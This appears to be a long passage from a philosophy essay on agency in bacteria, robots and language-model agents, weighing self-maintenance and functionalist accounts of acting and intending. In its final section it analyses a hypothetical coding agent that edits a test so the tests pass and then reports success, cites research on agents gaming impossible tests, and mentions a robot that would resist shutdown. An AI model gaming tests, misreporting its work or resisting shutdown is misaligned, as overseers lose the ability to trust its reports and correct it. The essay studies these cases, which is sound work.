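*Defining Agency* doesn't discuss thermostats, but we can apply its conditions to one that turns on a heater whenever the room falls below 20 degrees. The thermostat's activity doesn't make or repair its sensor or switch, and it could sit unused for years without harm. Whether the heater is part of the thermostat or part of its environment depends on how we choose to describe it. The thermostat comes closer to meeting the asymmetry condition, because by flipping its switch it changes the conditions under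 which the room warms up. But a resident chose the 20-degree target, and the resident suffers if the room freezes.

A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger when the battery is low looks more like the bacterium, because it does something to keep itself running. But if its battery runs out, it will work again once somebody charges it, whereas a bacterium that runs out of food decomposes. On this view, the robot would be an agent only if its activity preserved the robot itself, and returning to the charger only preserves its ability to clean.

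One might object that needing something is not the same as having it as a goal. A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it. It will go out without oxygen, but hardly anyone would say that it is trying to get oxygen. Defenders can reply that the definition requires regulation as well as need, and that the flame does nothing about a shortage, while the bacterium swims somewhere else. The thermostat is also excluded, because it doesn't need the temperature it regulates to keep itself going. This is a reasonable way to separate the bacterium from the other two, but it doesn't prove that a system with both need and regulation has a goal. Someone who thinks that goals require a mind will say that the bacterium only behaves as though it had a goal.

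### Why the definition does not mention life

Barandiaran and colleagues think that living things which regulate their interactions with their surroundings are agents, but that other things could be too. The processes that sustain one another in an agent could be chemical reactions, but also patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices, as long as they form a network of the right kind.

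A protocell that chemists built from scratch could therefore be an agent, provided it maintained itself and controlled, for example, what passed through its membrane. It would be artificial and have no evolutionary history, but it could still burst if it made too little membrane. So on this view, being artificial does not rule out being an agent.

That weakens one of the arguments against machine agency. Barandiaran observes that robots need people to design and maintain them, and that their designers impose the constraints under which they work. But the protocell would have had designers too. If it can be an agent and the robot can't, it must be because the protocell maintains itself once it exists.

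The definition might also apply to much larger systems. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that the three conditions do not include being alive, and considers whether groups, or people combined with machines, could be autonomous agents. She argues that an approach based on self-maintenance, unlike one based on intentions, can show that some of them are.

It is much less favourable to most AI research. *Defining Agency* concludes that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as a fixed function to maximise. This would exclude Khamassi's robots, since an experimenter sets their rewards.

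### From staying alive to acting for reasons

Pacherie thinks an agent must represent its goal in some way, even if only as a movement to be made. Mossio and other defenders of biological autonomy do not require any such representation. In their view, a white blood cell chasing a bacterium, a plant growing towards the light and a rabbit looking for food are all acting, because each interacts with its surroundings in a way that helps it maintain itself. Living things can also alter their own organisation when conditions change, which makes them more than minimal agents. On this account, a system can be an agent before it has intentions, and it may never develop them.

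Barandiaran accepts that bacteria and plants are far from having intentions. He and his co-authors introduce a second kind of self-maintenance to extend the account to people. Animals with nervous systems form habits, and a habit tends to last only if the animal keeps exercising it. Habits also support one another. Someone who runs every morning may go to bed early, which makes it easier to run. A network of such habits can give a person an identity that she maintains by acting, and it can have norms of its own.

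Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use the writing of their own paper as an example in *Transforming Agency*. An author wants to make a good contribution to philosophy because he thinks of himself as a philosopher, so he struggles to get a particular sentence right. This goal belongs to a set of interests and plans that together make up who he is, and his metabolism doesn't depend on it.

Barandiaran also argues that physical forces alone can't explain what people do. A whispered word carries about 10⁻⁹ joules, but it can set millions of people moving to another country. Pushing them there would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. To understand why they went, we have to know what the word meant to them. The energy gap can't establish this by itself, since a spark can also set off a warehouse full of gunpowder. The whisper is different because another word with the same energy might have sent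 the same people somewhere else, or left them where they were.

In his brief account of freedom, small fluctuations are always occurring in a person's brain, body and surroundings. The organisation of the whole person selects some of them and turns them into an action, and he says we might call this free will. Unlike Steward, he doesn't think it matters whether the fluctuations are random or determined by earlier events. For him, it matters only that we can't understand what the person does without referring to her own organisation and needs.

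This fits well with the account of the bacterium, but it leaves out what interested Davidson and Anscombe, which is that a person who acts for a reason can usually say what she is doing and why, and can decide that the reason isn't good enough. Barandiaran puts "reasons" in quotation marks when he applies the word to a cell that needs to eat. He says a detailed account of human freedom is beyond the scope of his paper, and he doesn't explain how those "reasons" became the sort that people can question.

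### Language models, condition by condition

In a paper revised in March 2026, Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They admit that if having a mind means processing information about the world, it is hard to deny that these models are agents. They reject that view of the mind because it provides no way to distinguish an action from any other output.

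They find that a language model is not an individual, because engineers and machines produce it and keep it running. After training, the text it generates does not change the model. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the network of operations that transforms the text, or even the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

As for normativity, the model is not precarious, because it loses nothing by giving a wrong answer. Its developers chose the measure of error that training reduces, so its goals are what other philosophers call derived. The paper adds that models can often find their own mistakes when asked but never notice them unprompted.

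That last observation is out of date. Developers now train models to check their work as they go, and these models often correct an error before a user mentions it. The paper itself describes training of this kind. It argues that a model learns the structure of purposeful activity from text written by people with purposes, and that further training keeps its output within bounds that people find sensible, but it denies that the model has any concern for reaching the goal. The case against the models therefore rests on their having nothing at stake, which better self-correction would not change.

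The paper judges language models more favourably on asymmetry. A chatbot does nothing until it receives a prompt, but each token it then produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model partly creates the conditions under which it continues. Connecting it to tools, a memory and a planning procedure gives it more influence over what it will process later. The paper compares it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and acts on notes and photographs he leaves himself. A language-model agent that works for days on sub-tasks it has set itself would presumably do better still on this condition, but it would do no better on the other two.

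If the models aren't agents, we need another way to describe what they do. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish an *action*, which an agent defines from within by its own norms, from an *operation*, which somebody else can interpret as leading to some end. They use "task" for anything that can be either, such as summarising a report, which is an action when a person does it and an operation when a language model does it.

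A language model is thus an automaton: it can carry out long sequences of operations without human help but can't set its own norms. The paper calls it an "interlocutor automaton", because it can keep up its side of a conversation and because it stands between its users and a huge body of human writing. The paper also calls it a "library-that-talks". According to the paper, a user can have a real experience of conversation with it, much as people can talk to an absent friend in their imagination, because the user supplies the missing partner.

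They don't mean this to belittle the technology. They worry that people who dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots" will overlook what the models can do, including how they change human agency. When someone works closely with a model, the model may help form her intention as well as carry it out, which no earlier tool did to the same extent.

These descriptions are useful, but they aren't further evidence that the models fail to act. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, could accept everything in the paper about how a model works and still call the summary an action. The disagreement is about whether an agent must have a stake in its own continued existence, which depends on how good the biological theory is.

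### Does biology need agents?

Some critics think the theory is unnecessary even for bacteria. In 2025 James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued that the concept of biological agency explains and predicts nothing. Biologists can already describe the bacterium's receptors, the proteins that carry the signal and the motors that turn the flagella. Natural selection explains why it has them. If we also call the bacterium an agent, we learn nothing new about where it will swim.

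The science writer Philip Ball has defended the concept of agency. He thinks acting with a purpose is central to what distinguishes living things from other matter, and that biologists have tended to discuss it indirectly instead of explaining it.

Barandiaran argues in more detail that such explanations are needed. When we sift flour, we can predict from the size of the holes which particles will get through, and we would learn little more by following each particle. Similarly, a cell's organisation selects what happens to its parts, but unlike a sieve, the cell is also made up of those parts. He also quotes the philosopher Denis Walsh, who points out that when circumstances change, the same mechanism produces a different effect, whereas the same goal leads to different means to the same end.

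Both points are sound, but DiFrisco and Gawne could accept them. A sieve is not an agent, so the first point shows only that it can be useful to explain things at a higher level. A thermostat also keeps its end fixed and varies the means, by running the heater for longer on a cold day, and feedback is enough to explain this.

Defenders need a case where it matters that the norms come from the system's own upkeep, and their favourite example, a swimming bacterium, is not ideal. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use and ignores some that it can, so its steering can work without any signal from its metabolism. Natural selection easily explains this, since the receptors only had to detect things that usually came with food. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying a bacterium whose steering does depend on its metabolism, but then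 some bacteria that seemed to be obvious agents may not qualify.

Reflexes such as the widening of the pupils raise the same difficulty in animals, because they help the animal but seem to work without involving the rest of it. The paper requires the agent *as a whole* to regulate what it does, but leaves open whether reflexes count as agency. Frankfurt's problem of distinguishing guidance by an agent from guidance by a mechanism therefore remains.

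None of this shows that the definition is wrong. DiFrisco and Gawne are asking whether a concept helps biologists, and a definition of acting could be correct without helping anyone design an experiment. But their criticism does count against Barandiaran's further claim that scientists need to talk about agents.

### Animals that act against their own survival

Some behaviours look like actions but don't help to keep the agent alive. People go on hunger strike, for example. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, the sting tears out of her body and she dies. Many female octopuses stop eating while they guard their eggs, and die around the time the eggs hatch.

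*Defining Agency* says that an agent changes its interaction with its environment in a way that helps maintain some of the processes that make it up. Taken literally, this would mean that ordinary mistakes, such as a bacterium swimming into poison, are not actions. The definition is clearly meant to allow for failure, so it probably requires only that an action be of a kind that normally helps. That reading covers the bacterium's mistake but not a honeybee stinging a mammal, which normally kills the bee.

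One reply is that the bee is maintaining something larger than herself, the colony. But then the colony would seem to be the agent and the bee one of its parts, which is not what we wanted to say about her. The reply also doesn't help with the octopus, who has no colony. We could say she is preserving her lineage, but natural selection already explains why animals do that, and her own upkeep would no longer be what gives her the goal.

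The other reply uses the second kind of self-maintenance. The hunger striker damages her body to preserve the commitments that make her the person she is. This is plausible for her but not for the bee. The reply also makes the theory more permissive, because almost any persistent pattern of behaviour might now count as a self. Each cigarette helps preserve a smoker's habit, but we would not normally say she smokes *in order* to preserve it.

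It also weakens the case against machine agency. If a network of habits can have norms of its own, an agent's norms need not come from food or cells. Barandiaran and colleagues welcome this and suggest that it gives robotics a chance to study agency in a strong sense. Researchers have since applied their definition to self-maintaining patterns of movement in a computer model. A robot might qualify as an agent if its habits died out when it didn't exercise them and each habit depended on others. The habits of Khamassi's robots would not be enough, because a stored value stays in the robot's memory whether or not the robot acts on it.

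## Agency as a matter of function and degree

Functionalists about agency think a robot can be an agent even if it does nothing to keep itself in existence. For them, whether something is an agent depends on what it can do, or on how its parts work together to do it, and not on what it is made of.

The best argument for the functional view of agency is a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace all the neurons in a woman's brain, one at a time, with tiny devices that respond to the same signals in the same way. After each replacement, she still plans to catch the early train on Friday, turns down a meeting that would clash with it, and tightens her grip when a glass is heavier than it looks. If she is not an agent at the end, she must have stopped being one along the way, although nothing changed in how she plans, chooses or moves. That is hard to believe, so it seems the material of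 her brain can't be what makes her an agent.

Barandiaran could accept this, because he doesn't require any particular material either, and the woman still has to eat. The argument also only shows that an exact functional copy of an agent is an agent, and no existing machine is a functional copy of a person. Functionalists therefore have to say which functions matter. Some of their answers count almost anything as an agent, while others may exclude most animals.

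### Earthquakes, matchboxes and chatbots

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders wanted a concept of agent that people could apply to software without first deciding whether it has a mind. They begin by describing an agent very loosely, as a system that initiates a change in its environment, produces an effect on it or exerts power over it. They admit that at this level of detail a man is no different from an earthquake.

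They don't stop there, however. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three guidelines for being an agent:

- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

An earthquake presumably fails the last guideline, since it doesn't learn from experience. But whether a system meets the guidelines depends on the "level of abstraction", which is the set of features we have chosen to observe.

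Floridi illustrates this with Menace, a device for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, containing coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played, and if it draws or wins, he adds more of the same colours. After enough games it no longer loses. An observer of a single game sees no learning, so at that level Menace is not an agent. Over a whole tournament its play visibly improves, so at that level it is one. Looking inside the boxes reveals that a fixed rule determines how the beads change, so at that level Menace is neither adaptive nor an agent.

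That last verdict is hard to accept. A neuroscientist with complete knowledge of a child's brain might also find fixed rules by which its connections change, but the child would not stop being an agent as a result. Floridi holds that some levels of abstraction are better than others, depending on how well they suit our purpose. But the three guidelines don't help us decide which level suits the question of whether Menace acts.

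In 2023 Floridi applied his view to ChatGPT. He argued that language models have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to understand anything, and he called the result agency without intelligence. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), replies that ChatGPT produced meaningful text only in collaboration with an intelligent human, who had to write a suitable prompt, judge the answer and correct it.

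This reply is less convincing for the language-model agents that followed. Chai and Railton describe a user who asks an assistant to buy a cinema ticket. The assistant looks up showtimes and reviews, takes account of films the user has liked before, and buys the ticket. The user still supplies the task but no longer checks each step.

Van Lier also objects that Floridi's concept is too broad to explain anything. If Jan and the earthquake are both agents, "agent" means little more than "cause", and an adjective such as "moral" or "intelligence-free" has to distinguish them. She wants to reserve the word for things that have some control over what they do. Her objection is fair to the loose description, but less so to the guidelines, which earthquakes don't meet. Still, a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections could meet all three guidelines, and we would not normally say that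 it is in control of anything.

### Goals that help us predict

Daniel Dennett's account is a little more demanding, because it requires goals. Someone playing against a chess computer usually can't predict its moves from its physics or its code, but she can often predict them by assuming that it wants to win, sees that its queen is in danger and will respond sensibly. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. If it reliably works, in his view the computer has those goals, and we need not look for anything further inside it.

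Not everything qualifies as an agent. Dennett admits that we could describe a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, but the description would not help us predict anything we couldn't predict already. Dung makes the same point about a pocket calculator in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. The calculator gives correct answers, but it has no state that it keeps seeking out or restoring when disturbed, so we gain nothing by saying that it has the goal of being right.

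The usual worry is that this makes agency depend on the observer. A programmer who can trace every line of the chess program can explain its moves without mentioning its goals, but someone playing against it can't. It would be odd if the program were an agent for one of them and not for the other.

Dennett answered with a story about Martians who know enough physics to predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body without needing to think of her as wanting to buy shares. But they would miss that very different movements, such as telephoning, typing or nodding to a colleague, would have led to the same purchase. That pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it. Dung similarly treats minimal goal-directedness as an objective pattern in behaviour, which the intentional stance allows us to notice.

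This largely deals with the worry about observers, but there is another difficulty. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, points out that purely behaviour-based approaches let us attribute goals to a system only if its behaviour is coherent. People who think goals are real internal states don't need that requirement. A woman who intends both to catch the early train and to sleep until ten has two intentions, even though they make her behaviour hard to interpret. A machine might likewise represent conflicting goals that nobody could identify from its erratic behaviour.

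### Would it have done something else?

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a test for agency that an experimenter could carry out. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that links what the system observes to what it does. If *m* is the way actions lead to results, and π(*m*) is the policy the system would follow under *m*, then π(*m*) has to differ from π(*m*′) for some alternative *m*′.

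A thermostat switches on the heater when the room falls below 20 degrees. Its behaviour changes with the temperature, but its policy is always the same. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would switch the cooler on below 20 degrees and leave it on as the room got colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt its policy, it is not an agent.

But the designers would have wired the thermostat the other way round if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with its design process* would have adapted. Kenton and colleagues accept both verdicts, because they concern different systems. To judge whether the thermostat itself acts, we should leave out the design process, since the designers do all the adapting. Otherwise we could call a doorstop an agent because its maker would have made it thicker for a wider gap.

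Suppose a program has learned a driving game by trial and error, using one button to steer left and another to steer right. Its developers stop the learning and release it, and then somebody swaps the effects of the buttons. The program keeps pressing the same buttons as before and crashes. If the developers had trained it with the buttons swapped, it would have learned to steer that way instead. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program. A program that continued to learn while playing could pass the test by itself, as Khamassi's robots presumably would, since they found another route after the experimenters blocked a corridor.

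The test also helps identify the goal for which a system adapts. Suppose the player in another game collects keys because they open chests that contain points. If the keys moved, it would learn to look for them elsewhere. But if the keys no longer opened anything, it would stop adapting to where they were, so they are only a means. Points are its goal if it would still adapt to changes in how it earns them even when they led to nothing further.

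This test and the self-maintenance view can give opposite results. A learning robot passes the test even though it has nothing at stake. A bacterium seems to fail if it would keep swimming towards a chemical that had stopped being useful. Natural selection might change the bacterium's descendants, but that is more like redesigning a thermostat than adaptation by the bacterium itself.

The driving program can present a problem similar to the one with Menace. Suppose it has practised on many games with different controls and learned to try a button first and see what happens, and its developers then stop its training. Over a whole game, its policy is always to try a button and then use whichever one works. If we start from its second move, however, it steers differently depending on what the buttons do. The same question arises for language-model agents, because a model with fixed internal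 settings can respond to an error message by changing its approach. The result therefore depends partly on what we count as the system's policy, but once we have decided that and drawn the system's boundary, anyone who runs the experiment should get the same answer.

### Modelling what would happen

The test of Kenton and colleagues concerns what a system would do, not how it works inside. Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, requires something more specific. He proposes that the essential property of agents is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions, which means representing what would happen if they did one thing or another. A functional kind is a group of things that belong together because of what they do, like clocks, which can run on springs, weights or quartz. He intends his definition of agency to cover both natural and artificial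 agents.

The planner in Khamassi's robots seems to have this ability, but the habit learner doesn't. It could pass the test of Kenton and colleagues by slowly learning from its mistakes, but it still wouldn't be an agent by this definition.

The definition captures something important about acting, because someone who can represent the result of an alternative has a reason to choose one action over another. But chess programs have compared the outcomes of possible moves for decades, and few people think they are agents in the way a cat is. It is also unclear what counts as a model. Davoody Beni draws on computational neuroscience, including the free energy principle, a theory on which living things persist by reducing the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. Some supporters of that theory attribute models even to single cells. If they are right, the definition is less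 demanding than it looks, because it includes bacteria.

### A threshold for being an agent

Van Lier went on to develop her narrower concept of an agent with the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, hold that three factors always influence an agent's actions and goals:

- its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual;
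- its adaptive repertoire, meaning the ways in which it can interact with its environment;
- its external environment.

The agent's actions and goals change these factors in turn. A cat that has learned how its owner reacts to a falling mug may push off another, until the owner stops leaving mugs on the table and the cat has to find something else to do.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require an agent's actions to reflect its own past, so running without help isn't enough. They exclude self-driving laboratories, which can design an experiment, carry it out with a robot and use the result to design the next one, because people still prescribe what these laboratories do and how. They also exclude single-celled organisms, whose response to light, for example, seems to depend on their species and not on what the individual has learned.

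They insist on a threshold because we treat agents and non-agents differently. We rely on machines but don't trust them, and if a language model only resembles an agent, we should keep safeguards in place. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that agency itself is all or nothing, because we often have to make yes-or-no decisions about things that come in degrees. Parents, for example, trust a teenager to drive to school before they trust her to drive across the country.

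In 2024 they concluded that language models were not yet agents, but thought that one might become an agent if developers combined two existing designs. One was a program whose simulated characters kept records of their experiences. The other, Coscientist, used a language model to plan and run chemistry experiments. Much of that combination is now common. Chai and Railton report that most modern AI agents already have components for memory, planning, tool use and continual adaptation. A system with these components could have an accessible history, so the 2024 conclusion about earlier models doesn't settle whether it is an agent. It would still be open whether the system forms goals as the model behind that conclusion requires.

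### Profiles instead of a yes or no

Dung describes each system by its position on five dimensions instead of using a single threshold. The table gives a lower and a higher level for four of them.

| Dimension | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Attributing goals helps us predict its behaviour | It chooses actions by the value of their expected results |
| Autonomy | It can start its own behaviour | It also relies more on learning than on what designers built in |
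| Efficacy | It controls a physical or virtual environment under human supervision | It acts on the physical world without help or supervision |
| Planning | It has learned that some results are useful for getting others | It makes coherent plans over long periods |

Dung calls the fifth dimension intentionality, which means acting for reasons. Patrick Butlin had argued that a learning system with a model of its environment acts for reasons, because it represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals. Dung considers this only a high degree of goal-directedness. If it were enough for acting for reasons, calculations in a person's motor system that she can neither reflect on nor experience might count as her reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine with different goals and revise in light of evidence, and if it can also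 reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to act for reasons. He also assumes that consciousness is not required, but admits that this may be false.

On this account, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, scores highly on everything except efficacy. A program that plays a video game unprompted has some autonomy, but its efficacy is low because it affects only a virtual world. The question of which has more agency overall need not have an answer. On a single scale we would have to rank them, and we might even conclude that the paralysed woman is less of an agent than a robot that can open doors.

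A profile also makes it easier to see what people disagree about. People who see agency in bacteria have in mind the first three dimensions, which every living thing has to some degree, while Davidson's followers have in mind the fifth. Dung suggests that the profile could help with ethical questions, such as whether agency gives a system moral status and when AI systems might seek power. These questions may depend on different dimensions.

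Some of the scores are easy to change, though. Dung denied ChatGPT even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until somebody sends a prompt, and denied it minimal efficacy because it only produces text. A few lines of code can send it a prompt every morning and carry out the commands it writes. It would be surprising if that made a large difference to whether it is an agent. Either these two dimensions matter less than they seem to, or we should score the model together with the code that prompts it and carries out its commands.

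Chai and Railton also prefer profiles, but they say more about why the dimensions belong together. They list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Several depend on others. A system that represents its surroundings and has goals can assign an expected value to each possible action. It can then choose between those actions, notice when the result differs from what it expected, and do better next time.

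Chai and Railton say that the seven together form a connected functional kind, because a system that has them can pursue a goal over time and in changing circumstances. This gives a partial answer to van Lier's complaint about explanation. A sponge larva swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to attach itself. A grain of sand might follow the same path in the current, but if we moved the light, only the larva would be likely to change course. The larva and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room both rank low on the seven overall, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent.

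Chai and Railton also argue that autonomy helps a system learn. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached champion level in chess and Go by playing against itself, and according to its developers it improved as they reduced the human input. It learned where its expectations were wrong by acting on them. The developers chose AlphaZero's goal, which was to win, but Chai and Railton don't think that a goal from outside prevents a system from having agency.

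### Leaving out the agent

Even if a machine scores highly on every one of these dimensions, a critic can object that we have described only processes inside it and have not found anyone who acts. David Velleman raised this objection to the causal theory in 1992. On that theory, he argued, mental states cause a movement, but nobody *does* anything, and the person is only the place where these events happen. Adding planning and learning, or more of each, doesn't seem to answer the objection.

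Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, illustrates the objection with the octopus's arms, which contain about three-fifths of its nervous system. When an octopus fetches food, the arm itself determines where to bend, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. He argues that an arm meets Floridi and Sanders's three conditions, because it responds to what it touches, can move without instructions from the brain and adjusts its movements. But he does not consider the arm an agent, because its movements make sense only as part of what the octopus is doing. He thinks the outputs of an AI system similarly make sense only in relation to the people who use it.

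If the octopus's arm really meets the three conditions, they are too weak. But it may not meet them, since the octopus stores what it learns about objects in its central brain. The example is a weaker objection to more demanding views, because an arm makes no long-term plans and can't reflect on its reasons. Something can also be an agent even when we need to mention someone else to make sense of its behaviour. A courier, for example, delivers the parcel herself, though we can't explain why she goes to a particular address without mentioning her customer.

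Functionalists can also answer the more general complaint. There is no extra person inside a woman's brain who watches her beliefs and desires and decides what to do, and if there were, we would have to explain how that person acts. Velleman himself proposed that a desire to act in accordance with reasons performs the agent's role, which is to weigh the reasons and add weight to the better ones. When that desire contributes to what happens, the agent contributes, so he didn't conclude that the causal theory needs an extra person. On a functionalist view, the agent is the whole system that works this way, so describing the right organisation already describes the agent.

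This is a good reply, but it requires an account of what makes the processes parts of *one* agent, which a list of capacities doesn't provide. Chai and Railton say that chatbots lack a unified self, and that nobody has worked out how to understand the self and its unity in AI agents. This matters in the case of the patient with anarchic hand syndrome, because we could not tell from a high score for control that the grasping isn't hers.

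A functionalist could say that the grasping isn't hers because her plans didn't start it and can't stop it, whereas she can correct an ordinary reach in light of everything else she wants and believes. This would make ownership a matter of function too. This account works for her because she has a single set of plans to compare with what the hand does. It would be harder to apply to several copies of one language model working on parts of the same task, since each copy might have its own plan.

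## Whether language-model agents act on intentions

A programmer asks a language-model agent to fix a shop's program that calculates delivery charges. One test fails because the program charges £4 for delivery on an order of exactly £50, which should qualify for free delivery. The agent reads the files, runs the tests and tries two fixes that don't work. It then opens the test file and changes the expected charge from 0 to 4. Every test now passes, and the agent reports that it has solved the problem.

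This case is invented, but researchers have measured similar behavior in coding agents. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave agents tests that contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by disregarding the instructions. Leading models of the time often passed.

Davidson would say that the agent's output can be described in many ways. The agent replaced a digit, changed a test, made the tests pass, left customers paying a charge they didn't owe, and misled the programmer. If it acted at all, it may have done some of these things intentionally and others not. Anscombe would ask the agent why it replaced the digit, and it would no doubt have an answer. But it could have composed that answer afterwards, so we need other evidence.

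### If the tests were going to pass anyway

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition of intention that doesn't depend on what the agent says. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome when it would have had no need to act as it did if that outcome were already guaranteed. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which he knows the fire will do. He would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

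In a simplified form, an agent that does *a* intends outcome *o* if there is some alternative *a*′ for which

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with o guaranteed]

U is how much the agent values everything that results, and E is the average over what it believes might happen. The right-hand side is the value of the alternative if *o* came about just as it would have under *a*.

Suppose that editing the test takes the coding agent 1 unit of effort and that its alternative is to leave the files alone. The table compares three agents that all edit the test but each value a different thing at 10.

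| What the agent values | Editing the test | Leaving it alone | Leaving it alone, if the tests will pass anyway | Leaving it alone, if the programmer will be satisfied anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A satisfied programmer | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A test that matches the shop's rules | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the top row intends the tests to pass, because 10 is more than 9. It doesn't intend to satisfy the programmer, which is only a side effect. The agent in the middle row intends both, because it satisfies him by making the tests pass. The agent in the bottom row intends neither. It believes that the shop no longer offers free delivery and that the test is out of date. If a colleague were about to correct the test, leaving it alone would be worth 10, so the agent does intend the correction. None of the three intends to overcharge customers.

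The definition also counts means as intended. The agent in the top row intends the test to change, because leaving the file alone would be worth 10 if somebody else were going to change the test in the same way. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot has to stay switched on to fetch coffee, so it intends to resist being switched off, although nobody gave it that goal.

Guaranteeing a single outcome is sometimes not enough to make the agent choose the alternative. Suppose the edit makes the tests pass and also makes them run faster, and the agent values each result at 7. Editing is then worth 14 − 1 = 13. If only the pass were guaranteed, leaving the file alone would be worth 7, so the agent would still edit. The agent would leave the file alone if both results were guaranteed, because doing so would then be worth 14. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes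 that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good. This excludes side effects that don't affect the choice, such as the extra line that the edit adds to the project's history.

### Trying it on real systems

Nobody can look up what a language model values, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version, which builds on Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system then does something else. With the coding agent, she could stop the failing test from counting towards the result in some runs, and have the programmer accept the work beforehand in others. Suppose the agent edits the test in 40 of 100 ordinary runs, in 3 of 100 when the test doesn't count, and in 38 of 100 when the programmer has already accepted the work. That would be good evidence that it edits the test to get a passing result rather than to please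 the programmer.

Ward and colleagues applied the idea to a program trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. A program trained with coins in many places changed course when the coin was moved, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

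They also tested GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended him to get medical help. In another conversation, it was instructed to make the user say "banana". It kept hinting at the fruit when he said "apple", but stopped once he said "banana". These are single conversations chosen to illustrate the method, so they don't show how reliably GPT-4 behaves this way.

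In one example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended him to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with the explosive until the extra sentence named it, or that the sentence may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful. On either explanation, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive. The same could happen with the coding agent, since a remark about which tests count might make the model respond as though it were being watched for cheating. Varying the wording many times, or changing the files themselves, would be safer.

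The behavioural version agrees with the original definition only for a system that would choose the best policy under every such change. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful, but they admit it is unclear how far language models meet this condition.

The behavioural test also has a problem that better experiments wouldn't solve. Davidson's climber wanted to be rid of the man he was holding on a rope, and the wish unnerved him so much that he let go. If he had been certain of losing the weight anyway, he would have stayed calm and kept his grip. His behaviour therefore depends on whether the outcome is guaranteed, in just the way the behavioural test is meant to detect, yet he did nothing intentionally. The original definition avoids this problem only because it starts from a decision, and the climber never made one. To rule out this kind of accident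 in a machine, we have to look at how it produced its output.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They replaced parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. They gave the model a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and it continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

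Lindsey and colleagues found that when a model was writing rhyming verse, components for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it had written the first word of the new line. A model that produces one word at a time might instead improvise until the end of the line and only then look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they replaced "rabbit" with "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green", although this doesn't rhyme.

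These interventions provide much stronger evidence than a correlation would. The early state affected both the end of the line and the words leading up to it, so the model was choosing means to fit a goal. The state therefore represents a goal and helps to cause what it represents, which are two of the features that made Pacherie willing to call a motor representation an intention.

The detailed evidence of rhyme planning came from very little verse. A team seeking funding on Manifund, a website for research grants, complained that Anthropic had relied on a single prompt, and set out to collect more systematic evidence. *What's the plan?* (2026) later compared several language models and found planning circuits similar to those in Anthropic's Haiku model, so rhyme planning doesn't seem peculiar to one model.

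This planning is modest, however, because the plan lasts for only one line. Since "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, both options may still have been open when the line began, whereas on Bratman's account an intention settles what to do. To find something closer to an intention in the coding agent, researchers would have to identify a state that already represented changing the test before the agent opened the test file. They could then remove that state and see whether the agent went back to repairing the program.

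### Telling an intended word from a planted one

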